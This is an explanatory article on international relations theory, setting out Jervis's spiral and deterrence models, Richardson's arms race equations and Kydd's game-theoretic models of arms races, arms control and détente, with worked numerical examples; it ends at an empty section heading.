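# The Spiral Model, the Deterrence Model and Whether Arms Control Can Cause Détente

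## The dispute over whether arms control causes détente or follows it

Scholars and officials have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether limiting arms can itself reduce hostility between rival states, or whether the hostility has to fall before either side will accept a limit worth having. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the dispute its best-known form in 1976, when he contrasted the spiral model, in which arming breeds hostility, with the deterrence model, in which hostile aims drive the arming.

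### Basic terms

In arms control, rivals agree on or tacitly coordinate limits on the amount, type or use of weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleship numbers and fortified bases to favour defence over attack in the Pacific, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Limits do not need a treaty. In the Second World War, the main belligerents refrained from using poison gas on each other's armies without a wartime agreement to do so. Restraint is a wider term for any case in which a state, alone or by agreement, does not build or deploy something that it could. Disarmament means cutting or abolishing weapons, while arms control may change only the mix of weapons and not the total.

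Détente is a lasting reduction of political hostility between rivals, as distinct from a reduction of their arms. *Taking Stock After Geneva*, a Cold War essay in Commentary, distinguishes two kinds of tension. The crises before 1914 were acute. They brought threats, naval demonstrations and hurried diplomacy, and soon ended in a settlement or a war. The tension of the Cold War was chronic and reflected a deeper antagonism. The end of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 relieved an acute tension but left the United States and the Soviet Union enemies. The warming of their relations in the late 1980s was détente in the sense used here.

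In a security dilemma, the measures that make one state safer make another less safe. A government that buys long-range missiles to deter an attack also gains the means to launch one, and its neighbour has to plan for that. States that want only to defend themselves "get too much and too little", Jervis wrote in a passage quoted by the NonZero Newsletter. They get too much because they can now attack, and too little because the frightened neighbour arms in turn. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the US president's Science Advisory Committee, described something similar in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. He had worked on his country's defences for a decade and a half, during which the Soviet Union had matched each American advance. The only result he could see was that both countries had more destructive weapons and no defence against them.

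A security seeker is a state that would accept the status quo if it felt safe. A greedy state wants to expand even when it is safe; Nazi Germany is the usual example. A security seeker may still start a war if it thinks its safety requires one. It might, for instance, seize the hills across its border because it fears an enemy would fire from them. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) avoided the common label "status quo state" partly for this reason.

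### Three positions on cause and effect

Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, a 1991 article that looked back on three decades of the subject, describes a split among people who worked for disarmament in the 1950s. Some believed that disarmament could only follow a general easing of the superpower conflict, but more believed that it would bring the easing about. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an essay on the disarmament literature, lists among the literature's catch-phrases the claim that weapons are "a source, rather than a reflection, of tension". A passage at the head of *Unilateral Initiatives* gives the reasoning. Washington and Moscow had reached their tense situation through a long series of separate decisions to build weapons, each a response to the other's last, and every step had made negotiation less likely. If so, steps in the other direction might lower the tension.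 But a government alarmed by its rival's missile building may not be reassured when the rival scraps a few missiles, since it can attribute the cut to poverty or a trick.

William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in the Daedalus issue that trust between the two blocs, if it came at all, would be "a consequence, and not a condition, of arms control". He was answering the common objection that the West could not make agreements with the Russians because it could not trust them. In his account, the rivals begin with a modest agreement that relies on inspection instead of good faith, and each keeps the means to withdraw if the agreement fails. Each joins because it expects to gain more than it gives up. If the modest agreement works, it may create enough confidence for more fundamental controls, such as limits on missiles or on the production of nuclear explosives.

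Fox did not claim that this could go on indefinitely without political change. He thought that complete disarmament would certainly not come until disputes such as those over divided Germany and Korea had eased, and that no plan was feasible if either side insisted on world domination. The confidence he described is also narrower than détente. Inspection can show that a rival is keeping to a missile limit, and therefore finds the limit worth keeping, but not that the rival has given up its larger ambitions.

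Others hold that détente has to come first. They argue that states arm because they are in conflict and will not disarm while the conflict lasts. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports a version of this argument as an objection to the belief that arms industries and their lobbies cause wars. If such lobbies grow up in response to existing quarrels between states, governments have to settle the quarrels before they can disarm. The main example is the end of the Cold War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, writes that the waning of Cold War tensions "permitted" the superpowers to begin reducing their nuclear arsenals for the first time. Jervis had reached a similar view while events were still under way. Obstacles that were enormous under Leonid Brezhnev disappeared under Mikhail Gorbachev, and Jervis judged that changes inside the Soviet Union did more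 for arms control than new technology, clever proposals or shifts in the balance of power.

The sequence of events in the late 1980s is good evidence that political change can open the way to large cuts. It is weaker evidence that no agreement is possible beforehand, and Jervis said explicitly that he was not claiming this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, under Brezhnev and nearly two decades before the Cold War ended. The sequence also doesn't show whether earlier agreements helped make a leader like Gorbachev possible.

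Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies can usefully limit their arms without any détente. Jervis reduces their case to two postulates. The "fundamental" postulate is that hostile states almost always have important common interests in military policy itself. This was a bold claim at the time, because although even the hardest cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over some matters, most people thought their interests clashed most over weapons. The second postulate is that arms control and a sound military policy do not conflict. Both postulates depend on a changed idea of what armed forces are for. If nobody can win a nuclear war, the purpose of the forces is to prevent one, and a measure that makes war less likely serves both sides.

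The main application was crisis stability, meaning the absence of pressure to attack first in a crisis. Schelling wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack": two states that both prefer peace may still fight, because each thinks that the other is about to strike and that it is better to go first. Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Let P be the value that a government puts on continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, and let p be the probability, in its estimate, that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting is the better choice as long as

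(1 − p) × P + p × S > F, or equivalently p < (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose a government values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. If a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, striking first might be worth −20, and the government does better to attack if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 per cent. If the enemy's missiles are safe in submarines, striking first might be worth −90, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. An agreement that protects both sides' missiles therefore makes war less likely, even if each side hates the other as much as before. Such an agreement may even require new weapons, if they are harder to destroy than the old ones.

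Jervis accepted this logic but thought it left out too much. The usual treatment of crisis stability compares striking first with striking second and omits P, the value of peace. In the last example, a government that expects peace to ruin it, and so values peace at −85, should attack once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds one in three, even though the enemy's missiles are as safe as before. Jervis also found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one that both sides would have preferred to undo immediately after it began. Governments start wars for political ends. The second postulate also applies to fewer cases when the adversary is highly aggressive, because a policy that is bad arms control, such as keeping the adversary's missiles vulnerable, may be good military policy.

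Jervis's most telling criticism is that the arms controllers did not ask whether American policy was making the Soviet Union less secure over the years and so deepening the conflict. They knew that weapons could frighten an enemy into attacking during a crisis. Jervis thought they probably did not ask about the longer term because they shared the general belief that Moscow wanted to expand more than it feared attack. Schelling and Halperin's case can therefore be sound without settling the dispute about détente. They showed how enemies can avoid a war that neither wants, but whether the same measures would make those enemies less hostile depends on why they are hostile.

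Jervis opened the 1991 article by arguing that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts the field by views on what causes war. People who blame arms lobbies and militarist culture want disarmament, and people who blame weapons that favour attack want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want agreements that give an advantage to the states they consider peaceful. In 1922, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six warships for every ten of their own. States can thus use arms control to compete, so negotiations alone do not show that relations are improving.

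### The origin of the two models

The idea that frightened states can make enemies of each other is older than Jervis's work. John Herz, an international relations scholar, introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. A year later the British historian Herbert Butterfield wrote of "Hobbesian fear", the fear each side feels but does not recognise in the other. In H-Diplo | ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler treat the spiral model as largely an elaboration of Butterfield's work. The deterrence model builds on Herz's reservation that the security dilemma did not explain every conflict, and that ambition rather than fear might have driven Nazi Germany.

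The American political scientist J. David Singer brought weapons to the centre of the discussion with a 1958 article on the "armament-tension dilemma". In *Tensions, Political Settlement and Disarmament*, Singer (1970) thought it difficult to deny that arms and tension affect each other. However, how they do so had been hard to establish, and anyone who wanted to break the circle soon faced "the old chestnut 'which comes first?'"

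Jervis came to the problem through a dispute over American policy, which the historian Lawrence Freedman recounts in the H-Diplo | ISSF tribute, drawing on Jervis's preface to *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Critics of deterrence argued that the United States had armed itself because it mistook the Soviet Union for an aggressor, and that the Soviets had then armed in response, which seemed to confirm the mistake. Jervis did not accept that there was no real conflict, but he took seriously the charge that defenders of deterrence had assumed Soviet hostility without demonstrating it. He could not get the documents that might have settled the matter, so he turned to the more general problem of how states perceive one another. His models grew out of this dispute, but the contrast between them does not show which side was right about Soviet intentions.

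The third chapter of the book contrasts the two models. In the spiral model, each side arms to defend itself, which frightens the other, and then takes the other's response as a sign of hostile intent. Because the arms competition produces the hostility, limiting arms could remove part of the cause. In the deterrence model, the conflict comes from an expansionist state's aims, and weakness or concession encourages that state to demand more. Arms limits do not change its aims and may persuade it that the other side lacks resolve.

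Sources differ on how the spiral model relates to the security dilemma. Jervis told Booth and Wheeler in 2014 that he thought of the two as synonymous. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. This usage is more useful because it separates the dilemma, a situation states can be in, from the spiral model, which describes what then happens to their relations.

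Jervis wrote only of "deterrence". MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* notes this and adds the word "model" because the ideas amount to one. Glaser warns that the label misleads because readers take it for deterrence theory in general. The deterrence model assumes a very greedy adversary that interprets concessions as weakness, whereas deterrence theory makes few claims about how expansionist an adversary is or how it will interpret concessions. A person can believe that threats of retaliation prevent wars without accepting either assumption. Schelling, who contributed as much as anyone to the theory of deterrence, stressed in his writing on arms control the need to assure an adversary that it would not be attacked if it did not attack first.

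## How arms competition produces hostility: the spiral model

### One turn of the spiral

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are both security seekers. A's government has no evidence that B plans to attack, but it cannot rule an attack out, and no international police force would come to its aid. It therefore buys bombers, which it means to use only if B strikes first. B's government can count the bombers but cannot see what A intends to do with them, so it plans for the worst and buys its own. A's government knows that its own purchase was defensive and believes that B knows this too, so the only explanation it can see for B's purchase is that B is hostile. A now decides whether to buy more bombers while suspicious of B, rather than just uncertain about it as before.

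The spiral differs from a simple accumulation of weapons because of the conclusion A draws about B. Jervis (2001) wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the interaction "generates strife" rather than merely revealing a conflict that the states' goals had already created. A and B may have no serious quarrel apart from the one that began with the bombers.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives a real example of such reasoning from a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared three outcomes. If only Britain built a line to the Seistan region, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He concluded that,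 on balance, building was the better choice. He treated a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive and, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

### The structural and the psychological cause

The structural cause of the spiral is that nobody can guarantee a state's safety. Inside a country, people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer ways to do this. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies. When Ramsay MacDonald explained British naval policy to the Japanese between the world wars, he assured them that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis comments that the fleet was dangerous to Japan whatever Britain wanted. Even a state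 that is certain of its rival's present intentions cannot be certain of the next government's, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

Jervis compares this position with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters can trap a stag if they all keep to their posts, and they would all rather eat stag than rabbit. But a hunter who doubts that the others will stay does better to chase the first rabbit he sees, because he gets nothing if he is left alone at his post. States that all disarm are like the hunters who catch the stag, and a state that disarms alone is like the hunter whom the others desert.

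How much trust a state needs depends on how badly it would suffer if the others let it down. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an adversary had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not. It claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states, which made it a threat to them. In Jervis's account, some security seekers have room for restraint and others have very little. Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, restraint between great powers will be rare even when both are security seekers.

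The psychological cause is that a government may think its own peaceful aims so obvious that it reads the other side's alarm as malice. Jervis's example is the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars have reason to fear. On this reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence of Soviet aggressiveness. But a frightened Soviet Union would have protested as well as an aggressive one, so the protest was weak evidence either way.

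The MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the two models gives two explanations for this kind of mistake. The first, from cognitive psychology, is that policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side understands this. The second is nationalism. Schoolbooks that leave out a country's past aggression produce citizens, and eventually officials, who do not know why a neighbour might fear them. Jervis similarly complained in his 1976 book that American statesmen after 1945 did not see that their country's huge power was itself a threat to much of the world, even if they used it for other people's good. Domsalla quotes the passage in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*.

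In principle, a government can remove the psychological cause without giving up any weapons. Jervis argued in 1978 that something like this had helped produce the détente of that decade, because most American decision makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear American aggression. He cited a survey in which 36 per cent of US military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or just to expand. The survey shows that opinion had moved, but better relations may have caused that change rather than resulted from it.

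The structural cause remains even when both governments understand each other perfectly. Jervis's remedies mostly reduce what a state would lose if the other side cheated. Inspection gives early warning of cheating. A series of small exchanges is safer than one large bargain, because each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. A state can also make its rival less vulnerable, for instance by welcoming better protection for the rival's missiles, though it then loses some of its ability to coerce the rival.

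These remedies don't always work. If each of two states feels safe only when its army is larger than the other's, no agreement can satisfy both, even if neither wants any territory. Jervis called one such situation a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but can't get it because of technology, shifts in power or their own demanding standards of safety. He added that such cases contain no missed opportunities for a radical improvement in relations. Someone can therefore accept that fear drives a rivalry and still doubt that arms control would end it.

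### Van Evera's three types

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thought that Jervis had never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that this had hurt research. In *Three Types of Spirals*, he defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself, and classifies spirals by the error, if any, that keeps them going.

In a tragic spiral, nobody makes an error. A state arms knowing that it threatens its neighbour and will probably provoke a hostile response, because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera gives no remedy for this case. The obvious candidates are Jervis's measures and an arms limit that leaves both sides able to defend themselves.

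Other spirals come from a government's false belief that threats make other states more compliant. When those states become more hostile instead, the government decides that its first threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. Van Evera's examples of people who believed this include Kaiser Wilhelm II and Curtis LeMay, an American air force general of the early Cold War. His remedy is to teach governments that threatened states resist ("balance") more often than they give in ("bandwagon"). Arms control can do little until governments learn this, because a government that believes threats work will see a limit on its weapons as a loss of influence.

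In the remaining type, a government does not understand the other side's interests and injures them unintentionally. In 1950 American forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Washington did not realise that China considered it vital to keep them away, and China entered the war. For such cases, Van Evera recommends that states study how others see their own interests and stop whitewashing the history of their own conduct. Negotiations over a limit on American bombers might have helped Washington understand China's concern about the Yalu if the Chinese had used them to explain what they feared, but the limit itself would not have done so.

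Van Evera would keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts. But this usage settles by definition a question that scholars dispute, which is whether arming can produce hostility between states that make no mistakes.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model leaves out perception altogether. It has two equations, one for each side, and in the simplest version both sides are alike:

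dx/dt = ry − fx + q

dy/dt = rx − fy + q

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The reaction coefficient r measures how strongly each side builds in response to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficient f measures how strongly the burden of a side's existing arms restrains its building. The grievance term q covers any reason a side would have to arm regardless of the other's weapons. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained that grievance concerns the "treaty-situation" and not arms, and that it may be positive or negative. A side with a negative q is content and would disarm if nothing else affected it.

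If a is the average of x and y, adding the two equations and halving the result gives

da/dt = (r − f)a + q.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the two sides shrinks over time, so the outcome of the race depends on their average. The average stops changing at q/(f − r). Arms move towards that level from any starting point when fatigue outweighs reaction, and away from it when reaction is stronger.

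Some invented numbers, which are not estimates for any real states, illustrate what this implies for restraint. Let r = 1, f = 2 and q = 1, so that arms settle at 1 on each side. Suppose that A halves its arms to 0.5. B drifts down to about 0.9, but A is rebuilding in the meantime, and both sides return to 1. If the two sides instead resolve half of their quarrel, so that q falls to 0.5, arms settle at 0.5 and stay there. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson making the same point, that mutual disarmament "without satisfaction" is not permanent. The model therefore supports the view that political settlement must come before disarmament, although it is usually cited against that view.

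Now let r = 2, f = 1 and q = −1. Both sides are content, but each reacts strongly to the other's arms, and the average level of 1 has become a tipping point. If both sides start at 1.2, arms still grow without limit. If A cuts from 1.2 to 0.7, the average falls to 0.95, and although A rebuilds a little at first, both sides are soon reducing together. If A cuts only to 0.9, the average is 1.05 and the race resumes. B reduces its arms at first in both cases, so A could easily mistake the smaller cut for a success before B, having fallen to about 1.12, starts to rearm.

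If A cuts alone, it has to go below 0.8 to start the reductions. If both sides cut at the same time, each has to go only a little below 1, which is half the cut A would have to make alone. This is a reason to prefer agreements to unilateral cuts, at least when the two sides can reach one. But if q is 1 instead of −1, with the same r and f, arms grow from any starting point, including zero, so no cut is deep enough to stop the growth.

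Even in a model where each side only reacts to the other, a one-off cut can reverse an arms race only if reaction outweighs fatigue, the two sides are content on balance, and the cut takes them past the tipping point. Richardson suspected that the two sides were content on balance more often than people thought, because he believed that much of what people condemned as aggressive intent was defensiveness.

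Richardson also tried to find the tipping point for the race that preceded the war of 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay close to a straight line, which implied that spending would have stood still at about £195 million. Taken literally, a cut of just over 2 per cent in 1909 would have stopped the race, but four points are thin evidence for that conclusion. Smith (2020), an economist, notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that purely domestic pressures or a shared response to a third country could produce the same pattern of growth. Smith also reports that most surveys of the statistical work have found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted them better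 than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

The tipping point also depends on what the two sides react to. The lecture notes describe a variant in which each side reacts to the gap between its own arms and the other's, rather than to the other's total. Adding the equations then cancels the reaction terms, and with any fatigue at all, arms levels stabilize. Richardson rejected this variant as inadequate because real arms races do occur. But a race can be long, expensive and frightening and still level off, so the existence of arms races is weaker evidence against the variant than it seems.

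The more serious limitation for the dispute over détente is that q is fixed. In the deep-cut example, arms fall but the political relationship does not change, because the equations do not let fewer weapons reduce a grievance. One can treat x and y as measures of hostility instead of arms, and Richardson sometimes subtracted trade from military spending so that a negative value would stand for goodwill. But the equations then assume that hostility declines in step with arms, which a sceptic about arms control would deny.

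The usual objection is that the equations contain no choices. Richardson conceded this in advance, writing in a phrase Smith quotes that they describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". In *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, Arlt (2018) makes the same objection to all such models, which run automatically once someone has entered the starting values. In the example, B follows A's deep cut because the equation requires it, but a real government could take advantage of the cut instead.

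### Kydd's model of fear without bias

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, added choices and beliefs to the spiral model. Each of two states, A and B, is either a security seeker or greedy, and knows only its own type. A state is trusting if the information it has gathered suggests that the other is a security seeker, and fearful if it suggests that the other is greedy. Neither knows whether the other is trusting or fearful, so A has to consider both whether B is greedy and whether B thinks A is greedy.

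In the game as Arlt describes it, the states first decide whether to attack. If neither does, each decides whether to build weapons, which are costly but improve its chances in a war. Each then sees what the other has done and decides again whether to attack. Striking first gives a state an advantage. Kydd notes that without this advantage, two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

In the outcome that corresponds to the spiral model, nobody attacks at the start. Greedy states build weapons because they intend to attack later, and fearful security seekers build them because they think they may be facing a greedy state. Only trusting security seekers hold back. Two fearful security seekers would each be content with the status quo, but when they meet, both build, each takes the other's weapons as a further sign of greed, and both attack.

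A calculation with invented numbers shows why the suspicion is reasonable, even without wishful thinking or national vanity. Suppose A's trust, the chance it gives B of being a security seeker, is 60 per cent, and A thinks half of all security seekers in B's position would be fearful. B then builds. A greedy B would certainly build, which accounts for 40 chances in 100. A security seeker would build only if fearful, which accounts for another 30. A's trust should therefore fall to 30 in 70, or about 43 per cent.

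How far A's trust falls depends on how frightening A thinks it is. If A thinks that only one security seeker in ten would fear it, B's build-up should cut A's trust to 13 per cent. If A thinks that every security seeker would fear it, A learns nothing from the build-up and its trust stays at 60 per cent. Acheson's remark to the Senate reflects the opposite extreme. He assumed that no innocent country could fear NATO, and it follows from that premise that any country which objects is guilty. Psychological bias can still worsen each turn of the spiral by making a government too confident that others trust it, but Kydd's model shows that the spiral can occur without bias.

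The last step in Kydd's account, from suspicion to war, is more doubtful than the step from arming to suspicion. As Arlt summarises, the political scientist James Fearon has argued that war is so costly that rational states should usually find a bargain they both prefer to fighting, and that a first-strike advantage causes war by itself only in very unusual conditions. But détente concerns hostility more than war, and Fearon's argument does not challenge the claim that build-ups make rivals trust each other less.

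Restraint can build trust by the same logic. When two trusting security seekers both hold back, each learns that the other is not greedy, since a greedy state would have built up its arms. But a trusting state may meet a greedy one, which will build up and then attack it. Kydd also found that even fearful security seekers can hold back under some conditions, using restraint as a costly signal of their aims. He found this especially likely among weak states and states for which an arms race and a war would be very expensive. This implies that strong states that can easily afford a race are less likely to hold back, although other states have the most to fear from their build-ups.

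Kydd's game has only one round of arms building. He thought more rounds would complicate the model without adding much insight into spirals, and he may well be right if the aim is to explain how suspicion grows. But détente has to last, and a one-round game cannot show whether the trust two states gain by holding back once would survive the next new weapon.

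## How hostile aims drive arming: the deterrence model

### From concession to war

Suppose again that A is a security seeker, but that its neighbour B is greedy. B wants a province that A holds, and would take more if it could, but it does not know what A would fight for. It therefore asks for one small district and masses troops nearby. A's government thinks the district may be all that B wants and hands it over. B concludes that its threat worked and asks for the rest of the province. Eventually A decides to give up nothing more and says so. B has seen A protest and then retreat before, so it ignores the warning and sends in its troops, and A fights.

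According to Van Evera's handout for MIT OpenCourseWare, two mistakes lead to this war. A expected concessions to satisfy B, and B then expected A to keep conceding. The usual example of the deterrence model is British and French policy towards Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Under the model, a state should stand firm early, before its rival has learned to disregard warnings.

The doubtful step is B's inference from A's retreat. Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that scholars knew very little about how governments decide whether a threat is credible. A retreat might lower B's opinion of A's current leader, its system of government or the country itself, and Jervis found no solid evidence on which it was or how long the effect lasted. The Soviet Union took several steps against American interests after the American defeat in Vietnam in 1975, but it had also done so before. Other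 governments might equally have noticed that the United States had fought for years over a country of little intrinsic value.

Jervis did think that a rival will probably expect another retreat when the new situation closely resembles the old one. The mechanism is therefore most plausible when one neighbour makes a series of similar demands, as B does. It gives less reason to expect that a limit on missiles will bring a challenge over some unrelated territory ten years later.

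### When concession is dangerous

Van Evera lists several conditions that make concessions more likely to have this effect. One is that the rival is an aggressor and knows it. Such a state assumes that its victim recognizes the aggression too, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. But some aggressors sincerely believe that they are the injured party, and conceding to them may be safer than resisting. Van Evera's example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which he describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it.

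The legitimacy of the rival's claim also affects how it interprets a concession. If A returns a district that it seized from B a generation ago, B can attribute the concession to the merits of the case. But if B has no claim to the district, it has reason to think that A would give up others. As with aggression, this depends on B's own opinion of its claim. B's strength matters for a similar reason. If B is strong, it will suspect that A gave in to its power, but it has little reason to think so if it is weak.

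Finally, some gains are cumulative, meaning that they help the rival take more, as a fortified mountain pass does and a fishing right mostly doesn't. Once B holds the pass, it makes new demands because it can now enforce them, even if it has concluded nothing about A's courage.

Van Evera wrote about concessions in general, but his conditions can be applied to arms. A one-sided cut made under threat from a strong rival comes closest to the dangerous case, particularly if it leaves the rival with a military lead, which is a cumulative gain. An equal limit that both sides wanted is a much weaker sign of fear.

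Both models can operate in the same conflict. Van Evera's lecture notes on spirals, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, describe a state that bullies another because it thinks the other is a coward, perhaps because the other appeased it earlier. If the victim then arms and resists, the result looks like a spiral even though it began with a concession. Van Evera expected such conflicts to escalate slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the victim's resistance shows that the victim is not a coward.

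### Arms as a symptom

The deterrence model requires that at least one side wants something it can get only by force or threats, and would still want it if it trusted the other side completely. David Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Russia and China build up their forces because they want to displace the United States as the leading power, and that a treaty on the weapons would not change this aim. To support the view that weapons are a symptom of conflict, he quotes Ronald Reagan, who used to say of the superpowers that "we're armed because we mistrust each other", and not the other way round. Reagan's remark doesn't show that either side had hostile aims, because it would also be true of two states that wanted only security but feared each other.

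In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) made a claim of this stronger kind about the Cold War, tracing the rivalry to a partly geopolitical and partly ideological antagonism. Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans and had much bureaucratic inertia, so Moscow was unlikely to cancel a missile because Washington had cancelled one. But Gray accepted that large changes in the American defence budget eventually affected the Soviet one. His evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that the Soviet Union would answer each act of American restraint than against the idea that a long, general reduction might have had some influence.

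If a rival's aims drive its arming, the other side's restraint may have no effect on how much it arms. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that restraint usually has no effect. In the 1990s the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads, made unilateral cuts and almost stopped modernising its nuclear forces. In Dodge's account, no adversary reciprocated, and China went on to begin a major nuclear build-up. The example does not show what Russia and China would have built if the United States had kept arming. Restraint that a rival ignores may still be worthwhile if it saves money on unneeded weapons.

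Restraint can also give the rival a lasting advantage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the superpowers gave up nationwide defences against missiles. Gray thought that the treaty served Soviet strategy because it ended a competition in which the Soviet Union was nearly ten years behind. Trachtenberg notes that the greatest build-up of large Soviet missiles for attacking American forces came after the treaty. Since Soviet programmes ran on five-year plans, Moscow had probably decided on part of that build-up before it signed. The treaty did not prevent the build-up, but it is harder to say that the treaty caused any of it.

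At worst, restraint encourages new demands, as A's concessions did. Showing this would require evidence that a rival's leaders saw an arms agreement as a sign of weakness and therefore demanded more. The examples of nuclear testing and missile defence contain no such evidence.

These possibilities call for different policies. If the rival ignores restraint, a government can decide how much to build based on cost and its own needs. If the government fears giving the rival a lasting advantage, it can insist on limits that require both sides to give up about as much. Only the fear that the rival will make new demands is a reason to refuse even a fair and verifiable limit, and that fear depends on the least certain step in the model.

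### Kydd's model of the hawk's view

Three years after his model of the spiral, Kydd, in *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), built one for what he called the hawk perspective. Two states dispute something that they can divide in any proportion, such as a stretch of territory. One state's gain is the other's loss, and both know it, so neither has any doubt about the other's motives. In Arlt's account, the game goes as follows:

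1. One state, the challenger, proposes a new division, and the other, the defender, accepts or refuses.
2. The challenger decides how much of its income to spend on arms, and then the defender does the same. Arms improve a state's chance of winning a war but leave it less to consume.
3. The challenger makes another proposal, and the defender again accepts or refuses.
4. Each side decides whether to attack. The winner of a war takes everything, and both sides bear its costs.

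A hypothetical example shows what the arms achieve. Suppose the challenger would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory by fighting. Leaving aside spending on arms, a war is worth p − 0.1 of the territory to the challenger, which will fight rather than accept a smaller share. The defender will concede up to p + 0.1 to avoid a war. If p is 0.5, both sides prefer peace to war as long as the challenger gets between 40 and 60 per cent. A challenger that already holds half cannot credibly threaten to attack, so the division stays the same.

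If the challenger arms until p is 0.8, the range moves to between 70 and 90 per cent. War is now worth more to the challenger than the half it holds, so its threat is credible and it can demand 90 per cent. The defender can prevent this by buying enough arms to keep p at 0.6 or below.

If each side knew what the other could afford, both would foresee all this, settle at once, and keep only the arms they needed to protect the settlement. In Kydd's model, a race can arise only if the defender does not know whether the challenger can afford a build-up. A poor challenger then has a reason to make the same demand as a rich one.

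Suppose that the defender loses 20 by giving in to the demand. If it refuses, it loses nothing against a poor challenger, which cannot afford to back the demand up, but 30 against a rich one, because it pays for a race and then has to concede anyway. The defender therefore concedes if it puts the chance of a rich challenger above two in three. There is then no race, although the defender may have given way to a bluff. If it puts the chance lower, it refuses, and the challenger's spending then reveals which type it is. A rich challenger arms heavily and gets its concession in the next round of bargaining, while a poor one buys only enough to protect what it has.

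Kydd concluded that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed. In the model, states race because the defender is unsure of the challenger's strength, and while that uncertainty lasts they will presumably also find it hard to agree on fair limits. Once they know their relative strength, they have little reason to race, so a treaty would prevent little. No race in the model ends in war, and Kydd also concluded that arms races do not necessarily make war more likely and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power.

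The absence of war in Kydd's model depends heavily on his assumptions that the states can divide the territory, that striking first brings no advantage, and that military spending reveals the one thing the defender does not know. Arlt compares this model with Branislav Slantchev's 2005 model, in which the states cannot divide the territory and the defender does not know how much the challenger values it. An arms race in Slantchev's model can end in war or in one side backing down. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) used a different game and found that races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that the absence of a race can sometimes lead to violence.

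A model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, also in Arlt's survey, is closer to the hawk's worry about restraint. In it, war breaks out when a heavily armed state faces a lightly armed one. If both were lightly armed, either could gain by building up before the other could respond.

Kydd's model is less helpful on détente because it assumes that restraint cannot improve relations. His two states want the same territory and always will, so nothing they do can make them less hostile, just as nothing in Richardson's equations can reduce a grievance. Kydd's model also leaves out the inference at the centre of the deterrence model, because a concession in it settles the dispute and does not encourage further demands. It does show how rivals with opposed aims might race without fighting.

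### Gray's paradox

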